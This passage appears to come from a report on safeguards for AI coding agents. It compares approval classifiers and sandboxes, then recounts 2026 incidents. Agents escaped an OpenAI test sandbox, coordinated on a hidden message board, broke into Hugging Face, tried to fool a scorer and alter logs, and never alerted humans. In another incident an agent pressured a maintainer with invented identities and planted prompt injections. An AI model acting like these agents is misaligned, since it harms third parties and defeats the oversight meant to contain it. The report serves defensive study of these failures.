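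That information consists of the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the actions the agent has requested. The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. It doesn't receive command results either, so text in a hostile file can't reach it directly. A separate filter scans those results for prompt injection, but when it finds something suspicious, it only adds a warning for the agent.

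This design gives the classifier little information about where things came from. In Anthropic's example, it can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented. In a security review, it also lacks most of what the agent has learned from reading a suspect program. By default, the classifier trusts the project folder and the online repositories linked to it and treats everything else as external, which suits a developer's own project better than a suspect one.

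After a block, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user. When the agent runs unattended, current versions skip the blocked action and let the agent continue, whereas the first version ended the run.

### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out.

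| Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary actions blocked (10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed (52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed (1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage stopped. That may be a good tradeoff for everyday programming, but a laboratory reviewing hostile code would probably prefer the first stage's error rates, because an unnecessary block would do it less harm than running malware in the wrong place.

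The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. None of the three tests measured how often the classifier lets an agent run a hostile program from a repository under review.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A request for a security review can be just as unclear, because it often doesn't say whether the agent may run the code.

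### How Codex's auto-review decides

Codex relies first on containment. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, when Codex runs on a user's computer, network access is off by default and a sandbox enforced by the operating system usually limits the agent to the current workspace. The agent must ask for approval to go beyond those limits.

With auto-review on, a second Codex agent, rather than the user, reviews these requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the reviewer sees the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and relevant commands and their results, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing information without changing anything, though it rarely does. It therefore has more evidence than Anthropic's classifier, but text from a hostile file is more likely to reach it.

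According to Trębacz and colleagues, a separate reviewer is useful because developers train the main agent to finish tasks, so it may treat an approval request as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether a particular action should run.

In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions from internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the denied cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

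In tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial actions that went beyond the user's wishes. It also denied 99.3% of actions prompted by injected text in three categories: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. The rate was 90.2% when destructive deletion and data tampering were included, although the researchers often agreed that the missed actions were not serious enough to block. These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's because the two companies used different test cases.

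Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating auto-review as a security guarantee. Their testers had already misled it into approving commands. Auto-review also never checks what happens inside the sandbox, so a hostile program that needs no access beyond the workspace can run without review.

### Approval and containment

An approval classifier judges the command that would start a program, but it can't supervise the program once it is running. A sandbox enforced by the operating system can, because it applies to the running program no matter why the agent started it.

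Claude Code has such a sandbox, but Anthropic's documentation says that it is off by default and covers only shell commands. Users can combine it with auto mode. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside, and in auto mode the classifier usually approves or blocks the request. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. Users can disable both fallbacks in the settings.

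| | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex with auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Off by default | On by default |
| What the approving model reviews | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Requests to go beyond the agent's existing permissions |
| Whether it sees the results of earlier commands | No | Yes |
| When repeated denials stop the agent | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

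In the default Claude Code set-up, the classifier's decision may be all that protects the user's files from a program the agent wants to run. With Codex, a wrong decision by the main agent does limited damage as long as the program stays in the sandbox. But the workspace is still exposed, and it isn't a disposable machine that an analyst can restore from a snapshot.

Anthropic says that its operating-system sandbox for shell commands is not sufficient alone for fully unattended work, and suggests running it inside a container or virtual machine. For its own staff, OpenAI supplements auto-review with a mandatory sandbox and a mandatory network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

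### The AI Now Institute's test

On 8 July 2026, the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, reported that agents asked to review the security of a software library had run a hostile program planted in it. The researchers, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov, tested Claude Code in auto mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Codex with auto-review and GPT-5.5. They added no plug-ins or special configuration. They developed the prompt injection attack for Sonnet 4.6, but it worked on the other three models without changes.

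Malware analysts treat running a sample as a separate decision from reading it, and they run it on a machine they can safely lose. In AI Now's test, the same agent read the code, judged it and ran it in one working environment. The approval systems were supposed to provide a second check, and both companies had named malicious or untrusted code as something to stop, but the systems did not prevent the program from running.

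In some runs, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8 noticed a mismatch that should have made it suspicious of the program, but ran the program anyway. An analyst who found such a mismatch would have good reason to isolate the file, or at least to resolve the question before going further. The agents had no rule requiring them to stop when they had doubts. A model that notices more won't necessarily be safer unless its doubts also limit what it is allowed to do.

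Even when the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether they saw any prompt injection in the library, both said no.

The test shows that this failure can happen under settings the companies recommend for long, unattended tasks, but not how often it happens. Khlaaf and Milanov say they repeated the attack successfully numerous times, but they don't give the number of attempts or the success rate. They stopped once the program had run and did not try to escape from a sandbox.

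The Codex result is harder to interpret than the Claude Code one. AI Now describes the program as running on the host, and The Hacker News says no sandbox prevented this, but according to OpenAI's documentation, a sandbox is on by default. The published account doesn't explain whether the reviewer approved a request to leave the sandbox or the program ran inside it without review. Approving the request would be an error of judgment by the reviewer, whereas running the program in the sandbox without review would be auto-review's documented behaviour, and the harm would then depend on what the sandbox let the program access.

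### Whether such agents should review untrusted code at all

The AI Now Institute recommends that organisations with safety-critical operations not let any AI agent take in untrusted data while it can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. It also advises against using an agent's output on untrusted data to inform security or safety decisions. Taken literally, the second recommendation would rule out even an agent that reads malware in a sealed laboratory and only writes a report, because somebody would use the report for a security decision.

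Khlaaf and Milanov don't think a sandbox solves the problem, since code running inside one may be able to escape. Coding agents' sandboxes have had security flaws, including two in Claude Code's that became public in 2026 and that Anthropic has patched. Malware analysts face the same risk every time they detonate a sample, so they take other precautions as well. The possibility of escape is a strong argument against relying on one sandbox, but a weaker argument against using sandboxes at all.

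Neither company had replied to a request for comment when ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you* was published. AI Now had contacted both, although the finding fell outside their disclosure policies, which cover the security flaws they ask outsiders to report. The Hacker News reported that criminals were not known to have used the attack. It also reported that there was no patch to wait for, because AI Now attributes the weakness to the design of such agents rather than to a particular version.

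Other security specialists mostly accepted the diagnosis. Roey Eliyahu, chief executive of Salt Security, told ITPro that an attack that works unchanged on two companies' products points to a structural property rather than a software bug. Four models are a small sample for a claim about all models, but the result makes it unlikely that one badly trained model was to blame.

Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI drew a different conclusion from the finding, arguing in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* that it doesn't discredit AI for defensive work. He blamed a common arrangement in which one process reads untrusted data, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier to restrain it. He recommended separating those powers and placing stricter controls on the agent while it runs.

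Mahammadli's narrower conclusion fits the evidence better. The test combined all the powers he lists, so it can't show that an agent with fewer of them would be unsafe. AI Now's broader warning still applies to the agent's verdicts, which isolation doesn't protect.

### Whether a person would have caught it

Khlaaf and Milanov doubt that having a person approve each command would help much. People tend to trust automated systems and lose concentration when they have to make the same decision repeatedly, and a developer without security training may not recognise the signs of an attack. Approving every step also removes most of the benefit of using an agent.

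A month later, Anthropic published evidence that supports these doubts. Its August post describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an approval request. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

| | Person blocked it | Person approved it | Total |
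|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have caught 943 dangerous commands, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests.

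These testers had less to lose than developers working on their own computers, and Anthropic had an interest in the result, since the same post announced that auto mode would become the default. The test commands were also clearly dangerous, while a command that starts an unfamiliar program may look ordinary, so auto mode's 89% can't be assumed to hold for hostile repositories. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to treat a person clicking through requests as a serious safeguard.

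People seem to decide more carefully when they have fewer and larger decisions to make. Users rejected 3% of requests to run individual actions, but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. They presumably rejected some of those plans for poor quality rather than for safety reasons. Even so, a laboratory might do better to ask the analyst once whether and where to run a sample than to ask about every command.

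Claude Code offers some ways to enforce that decision. A user can tell the agent not to run anything from the repository, and the classifier will treat the instruction as a reason to block. But Claude Code may shorten a long conversation and lose the message, so Anthropic recommends a fixed "deny" rule for any restriction that must hold. The stricter "dontAsk" mode works like an allowlist and refuses any action that would otherwise need approval. The "plan" mode can still run commands that the classifier approves, although its name suggests that it only reads.

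### Changes since July

Auto mode was optional when AI Now tested it. On 14 August, Anthropic began making it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. By 12 November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). More people are therefore likely to review other people's code in auto mode, perhaps without having chosen it.

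Anthropic has also strengthened the classifier, though it doesn't present the changes as a response to AI Now. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the repository and where data may go. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on the attacks that Apollo had shared and others that it had kept back. Anthropic also added sending private data outside the user's environment to the actions that the classifier is designed never to approve. These changes should reduce the harm an agent does directly, but the classifier doesn't review the actions of a hostile program that is already running.

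Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of auto-review before the results came out, so the 5.83% figure may be out of date.

The 720 attempts, none of which succeeded, covered only 72 different scenarios, so they are weaker evidence of safety than 720 independent attempts would be. If 4% of all such scenarios could defeat auto mode, a random set of 72 would still contain none of them about one time in twenty ($0.96^{72} \approx 0.05$). Attackers also don't choose their methods at random. Later in August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported that a targeted attack succeeded in 60% to 80% of a small number of trials,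 and warned that auto mode is no substitute for isolation.

### Products that test code in a separate container

OpenAI also sells a review product, now called Codex Security, that does not run code on the user's computer. It began as Aardvark, which OpenAI designed to look for possible vulnerabilities and then try to trigger them in an isolated sandbox. OpenAI's *Codex Security* describes the product as a research preview.

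OpenAI's *FAQ* for the product explains that each analysis or validation job runs in a temporary container with its own copy of the repository. The agent builds a model of how someone might attack the software, ranks the likely flaws and tries to reproduce them. The system saves the commands, their output and the test results as evidence, then destroys the container. The system may propose a fix, but a person has to review and apply it.

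If the agent makes a bad decision about what to run, the program starts in a temporary container, away from the user's private files. The design also keeps most of the automation that AI Now expects restrictions to eliminate. The system scanned more than 1.2 million commits (recorded sets of code changes) in 30 days and identified 792 critical flaws, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI joins the race in AI-assisted code security*.

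Codex Security doesn't completely separate reading code from running it. Its FAQ describes validation in a clean container, but also says that proposed commands run in the same sandbox as the analysis. The system more clearly separates the whole job from the customer's computer. A hostile repository could still mislead the agent into wrong findings, and if the container had an outbound network path, a program inside could use it.

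Unlike a malware laboratory, the product looks for accidental flaws in repositories that customers connect themselves, so its results don't show how well it would handle code written to deceive it. Validation works best for a flaw that the agent can demonstrate, such as a crash triggered by a particular input. It is less useful for hidden malicious behaviour, which may never appear in a fresh container. When an attempt to reproduce a flaw fails, OpenAI leaves the finding marked as unvalidated and keeps the logs, so an engineer can see what the agent tried and repeat the test under other conditions.

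## The OpenAI sandbox escape of July 2026

Codex Security runs each job in a temporary container at OpenAI. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from containers in a different part of the company, where it trains and tests its models. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test and left the sandbox to look for ways to cheat on it, not because an outside attacker had tricked them.

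### The test and its sandbox

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI runs tests like this before it releases a model, to learn what safeguards the model will need. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing dangerous security work.

OpenAI described the sandbox in a technical report in August 2026. Each run had its own container, with a command line and other tools but no direct internet access. The network controls were meant to stop uncontrolled outgoing connections, block forbidden destinations and show each model's network activity.

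Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package service that stored copies of public software packages. The service had its own internet access to contact public package libraries, so the containers didn't need to contact them.

### Warning signs before July

The trouble started in training, in tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach without internet access. OpenAI hadn't intended to set an impossible task. The agent tried and failed to get online through the package service and left a file there in the process. (OpenAI's timeline also lists a file that agents wrote there on 20 April, without explaining its purpose.)

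On 12 May, an agent that was missing a different file left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. By the next day, other agents had found notes like this and were adding their own, using the service to communicate. By 26 May, agents had found a flaw in the service that let them use its internet access.

An internal OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, when it saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the package service, and the next day a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. The staff who investigated traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. They recognised that agents were using the service as a message board and a route to other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.

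Late on 4 July, the agents used the service so heavily that it went down. Responders then discovered that agents had administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, removed the agents' shared credential, blocked the flaw they knew about and built a new copy. As a side effect, the rebuild erased the message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the response did not know about the board or its significance. Security tests resumed on 7 July.

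### The break-in at Hugging Face

Agents were back on the internet by 8 July, again through the package service, and they soon had a new message board. On 9 July, two agents broke out of their containers into the virtual machines around them. One of them then tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls stopped it, so it exploited flaws in the package service instead.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Over the next three days, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. In a forensic analysis cited by The Decoder, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days. The agents also got into four accounts on four other online services,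 according to OpenAI's (2026) update to its first disclosure.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were responsible. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Agents gained administrator access to a whole cluster of machines there the same day.

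On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Hugging Face had noticed the attack days before OpenAI did, and OpenAI linked the agents to the attack 12 days after they got back onto the internet.

### Impossible tasks and rewarded shortcuts

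An unreleased research prototype, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

Persistence becomes a problem when a task can't be done. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved:

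$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47.$$

Impossibility may not explain all of this effect. Agents also use more reasoning on hard tasks, and the more reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent, the more likely it was to find and join the board. Some agents were allowed far more reasoning than users of OpenAI's public products.

Training had also made the behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning that models wrote during training and found that they probed their environment more and more over one of the training runs that produced the prototype. Some of this probing had earned rewards. In one task, an agent that had to recreate a program obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed at about the same rate overall, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data, rose sharply. A weak sandbox can therefore do lasting harm in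 training, because the system may reward an agent for getting past it.

### What outside investigators found

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. All three spent six days at OpenAI.

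OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most of them probably never used the board. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the prototype and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Those shares don't show which model's agents were more likely to join, because they also depend on how many agents of each kind OpenAI had started.

The investigators disagree with OpenAI's first account, given in July, that the models were intent on finding solutions to the test. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes that count as correct answers. They had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, which led them to expect that a scorer would check how they had obtained the codes. Most agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about that scorer and how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't make this check, so the agents could have passed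 by submitting the codes they already had.

Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack joined quickly. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But OpenAI also quotes agents that called the activity unethical and left, and one agent vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner from a hacked system to ask for access.

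No agent alerted a human. The investigators searched all their transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some wrote that reporting wasn't part of their task, and others that they had no way to do it. A reporting tool would be easy to provide, but it might not have helped much, because these agents didn't look for one.

Many agents also aimed to alter the records of their own actions, mainly to deceive the scorer they expected. Wijk and colleagues found small successful tests of this in about 7% of the transcripts, but OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts may concern different logs. The attempts are a good reason to record a sample's behavior from outside the machine it runs on, as laboratories do.

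The investigation has serious limits. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts because they were so long. They caught some of its errors and expect that they missed others. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that some of their editing decisions reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

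### Missing rules and failed rules

OpenAI's set-up resembled a malware laboratory in several ways. Some of the laboratory's rules were missing, while others were in place and failed.

| Laboratory rule | OpenAI's set-up before the July outage | Missing or failed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the sample off the internet | No direct access, but a package service with its own connection | In place, failed |
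| Keep working credentials away from the sample | One credential shared by many runs | Missing |
| Return to a clean state after each run | A new container for each run, but one package service for all of them | Missing for the service |
| Watch for breaches and act on them | Alerts, and staff who investigated them | In place, failed |
| Monitor what the agents write in their reasoning (no laboratory equivalent) | Software existed but did not run on these tests | Missing |

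OpenAI's block on direct connections worked when an agent ran into it on 9 July. The weak point was the package service, which was in effect the only entry on the agents' allowlist and could be made to connect to almost anything on the internet. OpenAI could have closed this path by filling the service with packages in advance and then disconnecting it from the internet, but agents would then have lacked any package that nobody had thought to include.

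Keeping the shared credential where agents could use it broke the rule against leaving real secrets within a sample's reach. Agents could use it to write to the first message board without exploiting any flaw, and they later used it as a starting point for gaining administrator access. Removing it in July did not solve the problem, because agents found a way to post messages on the rebuilt service without it.

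Starting each run in a new container is equivalent to restoring a snapshot, but it did not reset the package service, which kept whatever the agents left there. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys left over from the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator access.

The model can also carry what it learned from one run to the next, whereas a malware sample is the same file at every detonation. OpenAI had trained the prototype during the weeks when the first message board existed, and the prototype's agents set up a new board within three days of the rebuild. The training may well have made that easier, and restoring the environment can't undo training.

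Monitoring failed because staff who noticed warning signs did not stop the activity in time. A team saw the message board in May and responders saw it in June, but the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

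The missing rules are easier to fix, since OpenAI can adopt them. The flaws in the package service are a stronger argument against relying on a sandbox alone, because nobody knew about them and so nobody could have patched them in advance. A laboratory can follow its rules correctly and still fail to contain an agent that finds new flaws, unless another barrier stops it.

### Relevance to security-review agents

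A security-review agent differs from these agents in important ways. The main model was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, its task was to attack software, and its usual safeguards were off. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and tooling of a public product. (OpenAI names the product as ChatGPT in one passage of its technical report and Codex in another.)

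OpenAI gives only the relative fall, so the remaining risk is unclear. As a hypothetical example, if the rate fell from 20% of runs to 0.2%, a company that ran 1,000 such tasks would still expect two cases. If the runs were independent, the chance of at least one case would be 86% ($1 - 0.998^{1000}$). A single case may cause wider trouble, because in July one agent's discovery could spread to hundreds of others through the message board.

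OpenAI also ran its auto-review system on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. That is encouraging, but AI Now's test showed that the same kind of reviewer can miss a hostile program. Records of a past attack also don't show how the agents would have responded to being blocked.

The first warning signs, however, came from tasks involving a spreadsheet and a missing data file, so an agent doesn't need an offensive task to start probing its sandbox. An agent reviewing code can easily get an impossible task too, such as building a project whose dependencies no longer exist or reproducing a flaw that isn't there. Codex Security handles the second case sensibly because it can leave a finding marked as unvalidated, but an agent whose instructions allow only success can't stop that way.

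An AI reviewer also needs much of what the escaped agents had. It needs tools, enough persistence to follow a long investigation, and a connection to its model unless the model runs locally. If it builds software, it probably needs packages too. A company that sends all its review agents through one shared package service would recreate the path that OpenAI's agents used. A single agent on its own network, however, would have no peers to share discoveries with.

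In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent wrote that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. An agent reviewing malware could similarly mistake text planted in a sample for permission, a risk that was absent at OpenAI.

The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often a review agent would try to escape, but much better evidence about design. A container with one permitted service is only as secure as that service, and anyone planning a review laboratory should assume that a capable agent may examine it for flaws.

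### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first blocked ExploitGym, removed the package service from the affected research environment and temporarily cut off all outgoing network access there. It shut down the prototype and related models and restricted access to their files. It also paused some of its training for two weeks, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

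The longer-term changes follow laboratory practice more closely. High-risk code must run in virtual-machine sandboxes behind two separate network barriers, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster. Technical controls prohibit internet access, whether direct or through another service, and are meant to keep a compromised machine from changing its own network limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach.

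As an exception, some high-risk jobs may still use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. Like the old service, this one is permitted, so the new arrangement depends on it being much harder to misuse. OpenAI plans to have its own models attack these barriers regularly to find weaknesses.

OpenAI now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions. According to Virtualization Review (2026), OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI believes its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but it improved them using what it learned from that incident, so detecting the break-in is an easier test than detecting an unfamiliar attack.

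For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff had confirmed that something was wrong but let the run continue. OpenAI is also working on ways to stop a test automatically if nobody responds, and training models to stop safely when a task is broken.

### Disclosures by other companies

Similar cases at other companies mostly began with an open connection, so the models had no barrier to break. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents in 141,006 test runs. Claude broke into real organisations' systems after a misconfiguration left internet access open in tests built by an outside company, Irregular, although the instructions said Claude had no access. Anthropic initially considered these incidents closer to operational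 failures, but it later found a fourth and concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Meta's spokesperson also blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" after Meta's Muse Spark model exploited a flaw in another company's systems (quoted in Willison, 2026). The account of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, comes from the tester, Frontier Security, not from Moonshot. According to The Next Web (2026), a misconfiguration left the sandbox's outbound access open, and the model copied the test's answers from a public website without hacking anyone. A check from inside each sandbox before the test could have revealed all of these open connections, but not the unknown flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited. In the UK AI Security Institute's incident, the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving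 our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

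## The UK AI Security Institute incident of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organisation that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In late July 2026, agents in one of its tests took action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, whereas OpenAI's agents had broken out of a sandbox to get online earlier that month.

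### The test

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are realistic simulated networks. Each agent worked alone over many steps to complete a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models.

Each agent ran in a virtual machine separated from the institute's other systems. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' filters against dangerous security work to measure the models' full capabilities. Both choices were common in tests of this kind.

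On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff soon found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real software project. They stopped all runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* points out that the Tor traffic looked odd because the agents already had a legitimate connection. If the agent had used only that connection, AISI might have taken longer to notice.

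AISI then reviewed every run and found 19 actions that went beyond the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports how many Mythos 5 runs were involved.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

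Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. These rates are rough because the runs weren't independent. Some agents found and used things that earlier agents had left online. Most of the actions also came from a long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

### What the agents did

That agent searched the public internet for terms related to its task and found an open-source project. It apparently mistook the project for part of the test, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report that Willison (2026) reproduces. It then attempted a supply-chain attack, trying to get malicious code into the project so that it would reach victims through software they already trust.

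The agent researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code.

As part of the same effort, the agent sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. It also planted prompt injections where it expected AI coding assistants to read them, to get them to run its code. The malware authors described earlier used prompt injections for a different purpose, which was to protect their programs from an AI analyst.

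One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. Starting each run in a clean virtual machine could not prevent this, because the messages were outside the machine. AISI later worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. Risky Bulletin adds that Mythos 5 held back from more extensive hacking in some cases.

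### Misusing a permitted connection

No agent escaped its virtual machine, and AISI says that none tried to escape or to attack the institute's own systems. The isolation protected AISI but not the people the agents could reach over the internet. For this test, the institute had mostly left out the limit on external access that it describes in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*.

Malware analysts who give samples internet access usually restrict what the samples can do with it, and AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

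Restrictions designed for malware might not have been enough, though. A filter can recognise a flood of traffic or an attempt to send spam, but this agent did much of its work by opening accounts, proposing a change to a program and writing comments, which developers do on GitHub all the time. An allowlist of websites could have the same gap. If agents need to download tools from GitHub, it has to be on the list, and an agent may then be able to post there too. The operator would have to restrict what agents can do on a permitted site, or supply the tools in advance and leave GitHub off the list.

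This calls for different precautions from those that prevent escapes. OpenAI could repair the flaws that its agents had exploited in the package service, but AISI's connection worked as intended, so AISI had to decide what agents should be allowed to do with it.

### The people who stopped the attack

The defences that worked came from the people who received the agent's code. The project's maintainer read the proposed code, recognised the danger and rejected it despite pressure from invented reviewers. A member of the public also suspected that some of the agent's code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment built to contain malware.

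The second case shows the value of a malware analyst's precautions. According to a diagram in the technical report, the agent briefly had access to that person's sandbox, so the code must have run and given the agent a way in. Had the code run on the person's everyday computer, the agent might have reached private files and accounts.

The maintainer did much better than most of the testers in Anthropic's approval experiment. Deciding whether to accept a stranger's code may encourage more care than clicking through requests, but one refusal is weak evidence of how other maintainers would respond. If each had a 95% chance of catching such code, an agent that tried 20 projects would still have a 64% chance of getting it into at least one ($1 - 0.95^{20}$).

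AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance, and that there was no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

### AISI's explanation

AISI says the agents took these actions to complete the task. The task was hard, and in a number of runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed within the intended scope. Impossible tasks had also preceded the trouble at OpenAI. But AISI says the mistake in the prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since in some runs the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

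The open internet connection gave agents the opportunity. AISI had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Its general security monitoring eventually detected the unusual traffic, but the institute had no monitoring dedicated to watching this test in real time.

AISI also hadn't told the agents what they must not do online, as the legal news service Out-Law notes in its account of the technical report. The institute had previously been unsure whether models need such instructions if they are trained to behave as people intend.

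Outside experts disagree about how much to blame the model. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. Willison found the attacks unsurprising for similar reasons. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, considers AISI's experiment reasonable and is more concerned that agents from several companies keep choosing approaches nobody authorised.

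Both views have some support. AISI's choices made the attack possible, but the task was to break into a simulated network, and nobody asked the agent to deceive a stranger. Later experiments also showed that models respond very differently to nearly the same situation.

### Whether the agent knew its targets were real

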